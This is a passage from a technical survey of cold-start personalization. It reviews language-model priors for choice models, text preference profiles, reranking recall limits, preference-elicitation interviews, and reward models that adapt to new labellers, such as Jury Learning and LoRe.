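These weights become the centre of the prior. The researchers gave every weight a standard deviation of 1 and no covariance, a setting they chose using 100 Swissmetro respondents held out of the test. They also tried asking the language model for a plausible range around each weight, but the ranges were so narrow that they had to widen them about 16-fold before the system learned from new choices as quickly as it did with a standard deviation of 1. Asking the model eight times and using the variation between replies didn't work either, because that variation came mostly from randomness in generating text rather than uncertainty about the person.

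### What the guess is worth

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on six surveys of hypothetical choices and one dataset of real trips in London. They set aside 100 people from each dataset and fitted hierarchical Bayes models to the remaining 284 to 1,204. The table shows the percentage of test choices that each prior predicted correctly before any of the person's choices were known. The last column shows how many surveyed users the language model's prior was worth, as explained below.

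| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and facts | Earlier users | Earlier users and facts | Worth in surveyed users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 | 10 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 6 |
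| Electric cars, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 12 |

With facts about the user, the language model's prior beat an uninformed prior centred on zero by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on Swissmetro and the London trips, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing. Compared with random guessing, the gains on these two datasets are about 28 and 37 points. The uninformed prior did so badly because half the tastes in it favour whichever option has the most extreme attributes, such as a very slow one. It therefore gives that option up to half the probability, but people choose extreme options less often than that.

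Earlier users were still a better source. With the same facts, the hierarchical model led by 6 to 16 points, although its lead on beer could have been due to chance.

Most of the language model's contribution came from general knowledge of the task. Averaged over the seven datasets, the task description alone added about 16 points to the uninformed prior, and facts about the person added fewer than 3 more. These facts helped significantly on Swissmetro, the London trips and beer. The London and beer profiles included facts about what a person can do or already does, such as whether a traveller had a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass, and how often a beer buyer bought beer and what kind. For credit cards, the profile contained only age, gender and income, and adding it made the predictions significantly worse. The hierarchical models similarly gained 7 or 8 points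 from the facts on London trips and beer, and less than 2 on everything else.

Demographic facts can be more useful in other settings, as age and country seemed to be for Deezer, but guessing people's preferences from them risks stereotyping.

To find out how much data the prior could replace, the researchers fitted hierarchical models to surveys of increasing size and noted the size at which the models began to predict better than the prior. The table's last column gives this size, roughly 6 to 40 people, as measured by log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the option the person chose, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Measured by accuracy, the prior could replace a survey of about six people or fewer on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65, with a plausible range of 19 to 432. For Chinese car buyers, the prior had a worse log-loss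 than the uninformed one, and it matched a survey of six people only because models fitted to fewer were badly overconfident.

An older comparison was more favorable. On a 2022 conference poster for *Zero-Shot Recommendation as Language Modeling*, a study of film recommendation, Sileo, Vossen and Raymaekers wrote "1 GPT2 = 100 users", referring to the early language model GPT-2. They also asked whether its web training text might have included some of the film ratings they tested on.

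Most of Arcanjo and colleagues' results come from one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B. They also tried seven other models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on three of the datasets, and accuracy rarely changed by more than a few points. One of the seven, Gemma 3 12B, output implausibly large sums of money and had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on two datasets. The researchers tested no frontier models, and a stronger model might raise the exchange rate.

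Letting the language model predict each choice directly was never significantly better than converting its trade-offs into a prior, and was up to 18 points less accurate. AutoElicit, an earlier method that asks a language model for the average and spread of each weight, was less accurate than the trade-off prior on London trips, electric cars and beer, but more accurate on Swissmetro.

The advantage over an uninformed prior shrank as real choices came in. On the London trips, electric cars and beer, one observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. On Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, a gap of 2 to 4 points remained at the end.

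The researchers also swapped the covariances of the two kinds of prior. Before a user had made any choices, giving the language model's prior the covariance learned from earlier users changed its accuracy by at most 2 points, so its weakness was in the average preferences it assumed. But after 11 choices between credit cards, the language model's prior was right 70.9% of the time with its own covariance and 77.5% with the one learned from earlier users, close to the hierarchical model's 77.9%. As in Omar's example, the covariance lets an answer about one attribute improve the estimate of another. But estimating the covariance requires a survey, and once a survey has about 25 people, the average preferences it gives are at least as good as the language model's.

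### Preferences written in words

A new user can also describe their tastes. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) compared language models that used only such descriptions with collaborative filtering that used items people liked. The two performed about equally well when very few liked items were available.

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, found a clearer advantage for text. They compared a table of users' interactions, free-form text profiles of their preferences, and a short table of features that a language model extracted from those profiles. Text predicted preferences much better than collaborative filtering for users with little history, and remained competitive as the history grew. The extracted features kept most of the useful information, and combining all three sources worked best.

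How far such results apply to a user with no data depends on where the text comes from. A paragraph written at sign-up is available before the user's first choice, but a profile based on old reviews requires them to have already bought and judged several products. Someone who gives a thriller three stars and complains that the car chases dragged has revealed more than the rating alone would, but is no longer a user with no data.

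Descriptions of taste may be less helpful for chatbot responses than for films. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people's written self-descriptions or wishes for AI helped predict how they would rank responses. Neither produced an improvement distinguishable from zero. The test used the text only to measure its similarity to each response, so a model that reasoned about the text might do better. People may also find it harder to say what makes a good answer than to name a favourite genre.

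*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes profiles that a language model wrote for millions of Spotify users from their listening history and, optionally, a note from the user. In a test of predicting which tracks people would play, the average reciprocal rank of the right track was 0.937 with the written profile, 0.956 with Spotify's usual numerical summary of behaviour, and 0.962 with both. Only about 30% of users got better predictions from the combination than from the numerical summary alone.

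Fazelnia and colleagues also had a language model rank five tracks, one of which the person later played. The model scored 0.656 on the same measure without a profile, 0.776 with the person's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's. A confident description of the wrong person was much worse than none, which is a reason to keep a prior broad when there is little evidence for it.

Written profiles handle requests better than exclusions. Adding a request such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%, but adding "no electronic music" produced more electronic music. The system compares the profile's text with tracks by meaning, and that phrase is mostly about electronic music. A service that asks new users what they dislike would need to filter those items out separately.

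*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) compares user profiles written by a language model with a method that needs much less computation, averaging the numerical descriptions of everything a person has watched. The data were viewing records from 10,000 customers of a commercial service with about 240,000 programmes. For people who went back to at least one programme they had seen before, the top ten recommendations based on the written profile included 32% fewer of the programmes they went on to watch than the top ten based on averaging. For the 1,761 people who watched only new programmes, the written profile's top ten included 19% more. That gain was not statistically significant, but a 9.5% gain in the top hundred was.

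The second group is closer to a new user, who has nothing to return to. Its members also tended to have shorter histories. However, the written profiles skewed everyone's recommendations towards popular titles. Across all users' top tens, there were about 80% fewer different programmes than with the averaging method. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that language models learn more about popular programmes because people write more about them. They did not compare the profiles with a plain popularity list, so some of the gain for people trying new things may have come from recommending popular programmes.

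### When the right option is not on the list

The surveys in Arcanjo and colleagues' tests offered people between two and four options. A shop or film service has thousands, far more than a language model can conveniently compare for each visitor. Such services usually retrieve perhaps 100 candidates with a method that needs little computation, then rank them with a second model. The second model can't recover an item that the first step missed.

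Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, turned this into a limit on the final score. For each user, Wang hid one item and scored the ranking as 1/log₂(1 + r) if the item came r-th in the top ten, and 0 otherwise. The score is at most 1, for first place, and is 0 when the candidates don't include the hidden item, so the average score cannot exceed the share of users whose candidates include it.

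That share was between 2% and 19% on eight datasets of products, films and news. On Amazon's film and television data it was about 3%, so even a perfect second step would average no more than 0.03. Some researchers avoid the problem by adding the hidden item to the list. When Wang did this on three Amazon datasets, a language model's average score rose from 0.005–0.007 to 0.086–0.104. Such tests can therefore make a language model look more than ten times as good as it would be in use.

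None of the nine language models in the study significantly improved on the order that collaborative filtering had produced, and sometimes they made it worse. On Amazon films, three configurations of a reasoning model scored 40% to 50% lower than the original order. Giving a language model the collaborative filtering scores brought its results closer to those of the original order, apparently because it rearranged the list less.

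Only 15 to 40 of the 500 users in each of Wang's comparisons had any score to compare, too few to rule out modest gains. The users also had purchase or viewing histories, so this did not test cold start with no data. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) covers that case more directly and reaches a similar conclusion. Language models had some advantage when the right item was already among the candidates, especially when items had plenty of text, but that advantage largely disappeared when the candidates came from realistic retrieval. With better candidate lists, a small trained ranking model made better use of them than a language model did.

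This limit doesn't apply in the same way to a chatbot, which writes its answer instead of choosing from a catalogue. But it does apply if the developer generates a few candidate answers and uses a reward model to pick one. If all the candidates are long, knowing that Omar likes short answers doesn't help.

### Choosing where the guess comes from

If a few dozen earlier users have made the same kind of choice, the starting guess for a new user should come from their data. Chatbot developers usually have far more labellers than that. Facts about the new user are worth adding when they describe the user's circumstances or habits, and data from earlier users can show whether such facts improve the guess.

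If a new task has no earlier users, a language model's trade-offs are a reasonable substitute for their data, as long as the developer keeps the spread wide and replaces the trade-offs with results from a small survey once those are available. Text the new user writes is most promising where people can say what they want and the items have good descriptions. In a large catalogue, this text is likely to help more with finding candidates than with reordering a list based on someone else's preferences.

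Applying these priors to labellers is harder than the survey results suggest. The surveys had a few named attributes, such as price and travel time, whereas Liu and colleagues' preference vectors had 768 entries taken from inside a language model. Nobody can say how much a labeller would value an increase in any one of these features. A covariance matrix for 768 features also has 295,296 separate entries, too many to estimate from a few dozen people's comparisons. A developer would first have to reduce the features to a few shared factors or to named qualities, such as length and formality.

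## Choosing which comparisons to ask a new user

A new user's own answers soon matter more than whatever prior the system started with, and some questions produce much more information than others. Asking Maya about a film that 98% of viewers like adds little, because she will almost certainly like it too. She probably can't answer a question about a film that hardly anyone has seen.

We can quantify this with entropy. If p is the probability of a yes, the entropy of the answer is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain answer. Multiplying the entropy by the share of people who have seen the film gives a rough estimate of how useful the question is. The figures below are invented, and the calculation ignores anything we might learn from the answer "I haven't seen it."

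| Film | Have seen it | Liked it, of those | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous and loved | 90% | 98% | 0.13 bits |
| Obscure and divisive | 5% | 50% | 0.05 bits |
| Fairly well known, fairly divisive | 60% | 70% | 0.53 bits |

It is better to choose films by how much a new user's answer would improve predictions for other films than by how evenly they divide people. A film that divides people evenly is still a poor choice if opinions of it are unrelated to opinions of other films.

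### Interviews as decision trees

Golbandi, Koren and Lempel (2011) note in *Adaptive bootstrapping of recommender systems using decision trees* that new users may judge a service by its first recommendations and quickly give up on it. The paper proposes a short interview that adapts to the user's answers. At each step, the system asks about one item, and the new user follows one of three branches, depending on whether they like it, dislike it or don't know it. Earlier users are sorted into the same branches by their recorded ratings. At the end, the system recommends the items rated highest by the earlier users who followed the same branches as the new user.

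To choose the item for a branching point, the system tries each candidate j and adds up the prediction errors in the three groups it would create:

E(j) = e²(like) + e²(dislike) + e²(unknown), where e²(t) = Σ (rating(u, i) − average(t, i))²

The sum covers every rating by the users in group t, and average(t, i) is the group's average rating of item i. For the four earlier users in Maya's example, the squared errors total 34.1 before the first question. Asking about The Matrix separates John and Diane, who liked it, from Lucy and Eric, who didn't, and reduces the total to 4.5. Asking about a film that all four liked would leave them in one group and the total at 34.1. The predictions for a new user who likes The Matrix are John and Diane's average ratings, which are 5 for Die Hard and 2.5 or less for the other films.

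Six questions can split earlier users into up to 729 groups, so the tree needs many earlier users, and one careless answer can put a newcomer in the wrong group. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a more forgiving method, in which the newcomer compares pairs of app screens. It gives every earlier user a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each answer. The next question uses the pair of screens expected to reduce the entropy of the weights most. Suppose that four earlier users start at 25% each, two of them agree with the newcomer's first answer, and the method uses a 90% agreement rate for like-minded people. Those two users rise to 45% each and the other two fall to 5% each, but the lower weights can recover if later answers favour those users.

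In *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation*, Gharahighehi, Nakano and colleagues (2025) extended the tree to questions about genres and pairs of items. They used Yahoo! Music ratings of tracks, artists and genres, keeping 1,701 active users, 4,793 artists and 218 genres. They treated 90% of the users as new, with one known rating each. They simulated a 20-question interview by revealing the user's hidden rating, if there was one, of each item the system asked about.

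A tree that could ask about artists or genres predicted artist ratings better than the best fixed questionnaire, which favoured items with many and varied ratings. Until the 13th question, it also beat a tree that asked only about artists. This makes sense because someone's opinion of jazz immediately places them in a broad group, but the system then needs to know which jazz artists they like.

For the pairwise version, the researchers listed the 20 items that would make the best single questions and paired the top one with the item most similar to it, so that a user would be more likely to know both. This tree did better than one that asked about single items. However, the researchers inferred listeners' choices from ratings instead of asking them to compare artists, and assumed that people prefer an artist they rated badly to one they never rated. The result is therefore weak evidence that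 real people give more useful answers about pairs than about single items.

### Narrowing down where a user's tastes lie

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Cold-start Recommendation by Personalized Embedding Region Elicitation*, place users and items in the same space and assume that people like the items nearest to them. If Maya likes Die Hard and dislikes Titanic, she must be closer to Die Hard, so the method discards every position on Titanic's side of the midpoint. If v_i is the position of an item she likes and v_j the position of one she dislikes, her own position u must satisfy

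2u·(v_j − v_i) ≤ ‖v_j‖² − ‖v_i‖²

Every liked item forms a cut with every disliked one, so five of each produce 25 cuts. The system estimates her position as the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the remaining region. For the next question, it favours items whose cuts would pass close to that centre. It also favours items she probably knows, judging by their popularity and distance from the centre. After the last round, it averages the centres from all the rounds, giving later ones more weight, and recommends the items nearest to the result.

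The interview covers 100 items. The first 50 are a varied selection of popular ones, and the other 50 come in five rounds of ten. Using existing ratings, the researchers compared this with an interview that chose varied, popular items throughout. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, their method scored 0.734 and the other 0.628 on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings. The scores were 0.812 and 0.802 on a dataset half that size, and 0.132 and 0.127 on Amazon book ratings. Aiming the questions at the region made a large difference only on the 20-million-rating dataset.

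The cuts also assume that people never contradict themselves. To test this, the researchers flipped some answers from simulated book readers. The method scored 0.303 when each answer had a 10% chance of being flipped and 0.329 when the chance was 50%. That is odd, because answers flipped half the time contain no information about what someone likes. Much of the score may come from which books the readers knew, since the simulation made people more likely to know books close to their tastes.

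### Asking about the least-tested preference

For pairwise comparisons, the information matrix M shows where a new answer would help most. A common rule asks about the pair whose feature difference z is longest in the norm of the inverse matrix:

‖z‖_{M⁻¹} = √(zᵀM⁻¹z)

Off-C²PL, the grouping algorithm described earlier, uses this same measure of uncertainty as a penalty when it chooses a policy. Dividing by M shrinks differences in directions that the data already cover.

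In the earlier example, Omar and his neighbours had made 400 comparisons about length and 4 about formality, so the diagonal entries of M were 400 and 4.

| Possible question | z (length, formality) | Length in the inverse norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short or long, both casual | (−1, 0) | √(1/400) = 0.050 |
| Formal or casual, both short | (0, 1) | √(1/4) = 0.500 |
| Short and formal, or long and casual | (−1, 1) | √(1/400 + 1/4) = 0.502 |

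The rule selects the last pair by a narrow margin. Omar's answer raises the smallest eigenvalue from 4 to almost exactly 5. If new pairs arrived in the same proportions as the old ones, it would take about 101 of them to get one about formality.

The middle question would be better. The rule uses only the features of the two answers, not how predictable Omar's choice is. With his true weights, he picks the short, formal answer over the long, casual one 82% of the time, but a formal answer over an equally short casual one only 62% of the time. Under the BTL model, the information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The less predictable question therefore provides about 60% more information about his preference for formality.

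Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people's answers are ambiguous when two options are almost identical or entirely dissimilar. Their method accounts for this when choosing a pair, whereas the inverse-norm rule tends to favour large differences.

### One chosen comparison in place of many

Liu and colleagues use the inverse-norm rule in A²-Off-C²PL. The method starts from the pooled data of the test user and their neighbours. It repeatedly asks the test user about the pair with the longest difference, adds that pair to the matrix and refits the preference vector. After the last question, it averages the successive estimates, giving extra weight to the final one. For each prompt, it then chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, no longer subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

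The algorithm could list all its questions in advance, because the matrix depends on which pairs the user has seen and not on what they chose. An interview tree, by contrast, uses each answer to choose the next question. The algorithm also avoids subjects the neighbours have covered thoroughly. If they made 400 comparisons about length, it won't ask Omar about length for a long time, even if his opinion differs from theirs.

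Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theory limits the suboptimality gap after N questions to

√d (1 + γ̂√N_W) / √(λ_min(M̃_N) + N/d)

where M̃_N is the pooled information matrix including the N new comparisons, and N_W is still the number of comparisons from mismatched neighbours. Liu and colleagues argue that one chosen comparison can be worth up to d passive ones. If passive comparisons spread evenly over d directions, it takes about d of them to raise the smallest eigenvalue by 1. When only one direction is weak, a single well-chosen question can do the same. With d* equally weak directions, each question is worth d/d* passive ones. For 768 features, that is 768 with one weak direction and about eight with a hundred.

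The proof assumes that the system can find a pair of options that differ in any direction it needs. Such pairs are easy to write for length and formality, but nobody knows how to write two responses that differ in just one of 768 features taken from inside a language model. The proof also assumes that the other directions are already ahead of the weak ones by at least N/d*.

For a new user without neighbours, however, even 500 questions leave some of the 768 directions untested, so the smallest eigenvalue is not guaranteed to increase.

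In the experiments, A²-Off-C²PL started with 20% of the stored data and then ran for 500 questions. The table shows its reported improvement over two alternatives.

| Alternative | Simulated users | Reddit labellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen questions, but no stored data | 58.7% | 87.6% |
| Same stored data, random questions | 18.0% | 57.5% |

Only the test against random questions shows how much choosing the questions helps, because the other baseline started with no information. The gain was smaller for simulated users, whose stored comparisons were spread evenly over all directions and left little imbalance to correct.

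*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, found little or no benefit from using selected comparisons over random ones when training language models directly on preferences. It tested one selection strategy on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper suggests that random pairs work well because such models start with strong priors and produce varied enough responses.

Few new users would accept 500 questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which people took about 7.5 minutes on average to make 13 or 23 comparisons. At that pace, 500 would take about three and a half hours. A paid labeller might do that many, but a film service that lets people skip choosing a few favourite titles probably couldn't ask them to.

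### Inferring preferences from five answers

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the interview to five questions. Its method, CAPE (called PEP in an earlier version), asks directly about qualities of a response, such as how conversational it should be, on a scale from 1 to 5.

CAPE uses correlations learned from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. For each of 15 qualities relevant to a task, a Bayesian linear regression predicts the user's preferred level from their answers about the other 14. Each answer updates the remaining predictions without retraining, much as the covariance in a hierarchical Bayes model let Omar's choice about length change the estimate for formality. The system then asks about the quality with the least certain prediction, or the one whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the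 rest. In one example, it follows up with a question about humour if the user wants a conversational tone, and one about formal definitions if the user rejects it.

The tests used simulated users from *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model wrote personas with demographic details, personality traits and areas of expertise. For each persona and problem, the benchmark specifies which qualities matter, how important each one is and what level the persona prefers. A language model also played the user, answering briefly and volunteering nothing. After the interview, GPT-4.1 wrote a response and scored how well it matched the persona's profile.

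Li and colleagues had three people check which qualities were relevant in 20 scenarios. The three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.463, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The reported accuracy against their majority vote was 61.5%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The "true" preferences in these tests are therefore largely a language model's prediction of what such a person would want.

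Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. In the table, 0 is the score of a response written without information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the full profile.

| Method | Questions | Medical | Maths | Social | Commonsense | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model told to ask questions | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
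| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of earlier users | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points to the 75.5 scored by using earlier users' average preferences with no questions. The researchers emphasise CAPE's larger lead over reinforcement learning, 80.8 to 68.5. For that comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward given only after the final response, which made it hard to learn which questions had helped. On the maths problems, the trained model gave every user the same questions.

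The claimed reduction in questions also depends on this weak baseline. The earlier version, *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, reported 3 to 5 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning, while the later one reports 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer. The highest figures come from the social and commonsense problems, where the trained model did not match CAPE's one-question score even after 15 questions. On those problems, the trained model also scored lower after five questions than average preferences did without any.

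Choosing the questions carefully had little effect. Asking about random qualities scored within 0.01 of the best selection rule on the judge's 1-to-5 scale, and careful selection saved about one question. Most of the benefit came from using each answer to predict the user's other answers. Without the correlations between answers, performance stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked.

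It is unclear how much of this would carry over to people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that scores from stronger language-model judges correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses. CAPE's judge only had to check one quality at a time against a stated level, which is easier, but real users may not know what level they want.

### Finding the best response in a fixed pool

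UserAlign, the method that Pădurean and colleagues tested in their online study, generates 20 texts or 40 images for a single prompt and searches for the one the user would like best, rather than learning everything about the user. It needs a feature map but no data from other people.

In each question, the user compares the response that has the highest estimated reward to a challenger. The challenger is the response whose reward could exceed the first one's by the most under some preference vector that is still plausible. UserAlign stops asking questions when that possible lead falls below a threshold. Questions about responses that have no chance of winning would waste the user's time, even if they revealed something about the user's tastes.

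The usual confidence region for the BTL model shrinks too slowly for a short session. UserAlign, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, therefore treats every answer as free of noise. If the user prefers the first response, it rules out every vector θ for which θ·z is negative, where z is the first response's features minus the second's. If the answers contradict one another and rule out every vector, it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate instead.

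A single untypical answer can therefore rule out the user's true preferences. Omar chooses a short, casual answer over a long, casual one 73% of the time, so five such choices have a 21% chance of all agreeing with his weights. However, untypical answers are most likely when the user likes both responses about equally, and then a wrong choice matters little. In simulations with users who followed the BTL model and sometimes gave untypical answers, UserAlign still found good responses faster than the version with the usual confidence region.

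The online study had 960 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half followed their own tastes and half played an assigned persona. After 10 comparisons of food suggestions or 20 of images, participants compared the selected response with the model's default one, without knowing which method had produced it. The table shows how often people following their own tastes preferred the selected response.

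| Test | Response picked at random | After random questions | After UserAlign's questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food, 5 comparisons | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, 10 comparisons | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 10 comparisons | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Five random questions improved the food result by about 30 percentage points, and choosing them well added about 6 more. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so none of UserAlign's four leads over random questions is statistically significant on its own. Its leads were larger, between 6 and 11 points, among participants playing a persona. Familiarity may explain part of its advantage, because UserAlign keeps showing people the response it currently ranks highest, and they may stick with a response they have already chosen several times.

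The method also needs new comparisons for every prompt. Ten comparisons may be worthwhile for a video-game character design, but they are a lot of work for a dinner suggestion, because the user could read all 20 suggestions in about the same time.

### What the methods ask for

| Method | Questions in the tests | Needed beforehand | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview tree (Gharahighehi and colleagues) | 20 | Earlier users' ratings | Nobody; existing ratings |
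| Embedding region (Nguyen and colleagues) | 100 | Positions and popularity of items | Simulated users; existing ratings |
| A²-Off-C²PL (Liu and colleagues) | 500 | Feature map; stored comparisons from many users | Simulated users; existing labeller data |
| CAPE (Bose and colleagues) | 5 | List of qualities; complete profiles of earlier users | Language models playing users |
| UserAlign (Pădurean and colleagues) | 5 to 20 | Feature map; pool of responses | Simulated users; 960 people |

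The numbers of questions differ so much partly because the tasks differ. Singling out one of 20 equally likely responses takes at least five yes-or-no answers, since four can distinguish only 16 possibilities. Estimating 768 weights takes far more. CAPE needs few questions from the new user because it uses complete profiles from earlier users, which have to be collected first.

Of the five, researchers tested only UserAlign by asking people the questions it chose. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also tested a method with people, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, who each answered 15 chosen comparisons. Participants in both studies had agreed to take part, so neither study shows how many questions an ordinary user would answer before giving up.

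A chatbot can avoid a separate interview by offering two answers to each question the user was going to ask anyway. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies this arrangement for users who come once, ask a short series of questions and leave. The drawback is that they must read two answers each time, one of which may be a poor fit. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulated a similar service with 200 users, showing each one a response from the language model that seemed best for them and a response from another model chosen at random. Ten comparisons per user closed 29% of the gap to a service that already knew their tastes.

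## Reward models that adapt to a new labeller

A new labeller's answers are useful only if a model can use them to score responses that nobody has judged yet. Recommenders use shared factors, which are numbers stored for each film, to fit a new user's weights. A reward model for a language model can fit a labeller's weights in almost the same way, but it can't rely on numbers stored for every response.

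*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains why no table could have a column for every item in this setting. An item here is a prompt together with a response. Language models build text from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even with the smallest vocabulary and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 9,200 digits. Developers therefore use a feature map to compute each item's numbers from its text.

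### Predicting individual jurors

*Jury Learning* (2022) was an early attempt to predict individual labellers' ratings with a recommender's architecture. It tried to predict how toxic a particular person would find a social media comment. The data came from 17,280 people who rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", people disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

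The model combines a language model trained on tweets with a Deep & Cross Network, a neural network designed for large-scale recommendation. The network receives three lists of numbers, which represent the comment, the individual annotator, and the groups the annotator belongs to, such as those defined by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers point out that every comment is a cold-start item, because the model has to predict reactions to comments that nobody has rated.

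A standard classifier that made the same prediction for every annotator was off by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual annotators reduced it to 0.61. The groups accounted for just under a third of the total improvement, and the rest came from each person's own earlier ratings. A new annotator has no earlier ratings, so the groups-only result is closer to what the model could do for them.

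The researchers wanted to use these predictions to make a collective decision. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals, and the system predicts how each juror would vote. The later methods in this section use similar predictions to give each person a different response.

### Fitting a few weights with LoRe

LoRe starts from the BTL model, in which a labeller's reward for a response is θ_u·φ(x, a). Its feature map φ is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for a prompt and response. A newcomer's few comparisons can't determine 4,096 separate weights, so LoRe assumes that every preference vector is a mixture of K shared ones:

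r_u(x, a) = φ(x, a)·V w_u, which means that θ_u = V w_u

V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns. Each column is a complete preference vector that gives every response a score, called a basis reward. The K weights in w_u set how much each basis reward counts for labeller u. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

To learn V, the developer fits it together with the weights of all existing labellers by minimising

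Σ_u (1/N_u) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−z_i·V w_u))

As before, z_i is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses, and N_u is the number of comparisons from labeller u. The inner sum is the negative log-likelihood under the BTL model. Dividing by N_u gives every labeller equal influence, however many comparisons they supplied. Nobody specifies what the columns of V should mean. For a new labeller, the developer holds V fixed and minimises the inner sum over the K weights alone. This corresponds to folding-in for matrix factorisation, with comparisons in place of ratings.

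With K = 3 and 1,000 labellers, V has 12,288 entries and the labellers have 3,000 weights in total, which makes 15,288 parameters. Separate preference vectors for each labeller would take 4,096,000. Each new labeller adds three weights, only two of which are free because they add up to 1.

Omar's choices show how the fit behaves. Suppose the only features are length and formality, and training has produced three columns, "short" (−1.5, 0), "formal" (0, 1.5) and "long" (1.5, 0). With only two features, using three weights doesn't reduce the number of values to estimate, but the calculation is the same with 4,096 features. Omar's true preferences, −1 for length and 0.5 for formality, correspond to weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The last column of the table below gives the predicted probability that he prefers a short, casual response to a long, formal one. The true probability is 62%.

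| Omar's choice | Weights (short, formal, long) | Implied θ (length, formality) | Predicted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, casual over long, casual | (1, 0, 0) | (−1.50, 0) | 82% |
| Short, formal over long, formal | (1, 0, 0) | (−1.50, 0) | 82% |
| Short, formal over short, casual | (0.84, 0.16, 0) | (−1.26, 0.24) | 74% |
| Long, formal over long, casual | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 50% |

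LoRe's objective has no penalty that would keep the weights near those of a typical labeller, so after one comparison all the weight goes to whichever column most favours the chosen response. The earlier calculation did have such a penalty, and the same first choice moved the length weight only to −0.40. Stopping the fitting early would make this shift less extreme.

More columns can represent more kinds of taste, but the model then needs more comparisons from a newcomer to estimate their weights. Bose and colleagues chose the number of columns, K, by testing values between 2 and 50 on held-out data.

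### Labellers who want the opposite

None of the three columns in Omar's example favours casual responses. A labeller who likes them can put a weight of zero on "formal", but the weights can't be negative, so the model will treat this person as indifferent to formality. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, remove this restriction. They also split each labeller's weights into two parts:

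w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how the individual differs from it. A penalty keeps these differences small unless the comparisons support larger ones. A new labeller with no comparisons has δ_u = 0 and is assigned the population's preferences, as in a hierarchical Bayes model.

The researchers compared the two approaches on 60 simulated labellers, many of whom had opposite preferences about the same responses. With one column, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as guessing, while the version with signed weights predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two columns, because it could use the second for the opposite of the first. LoRe can therefore model opposite preferences despite the restriction, but it needs extra columns and extra comparisons to fit them.

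With real labellers, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the individual part of the weights. They also reported that a bug in LoRe's data preparation had inflated its published accuracy.

### Other ways to learn the shared rewards

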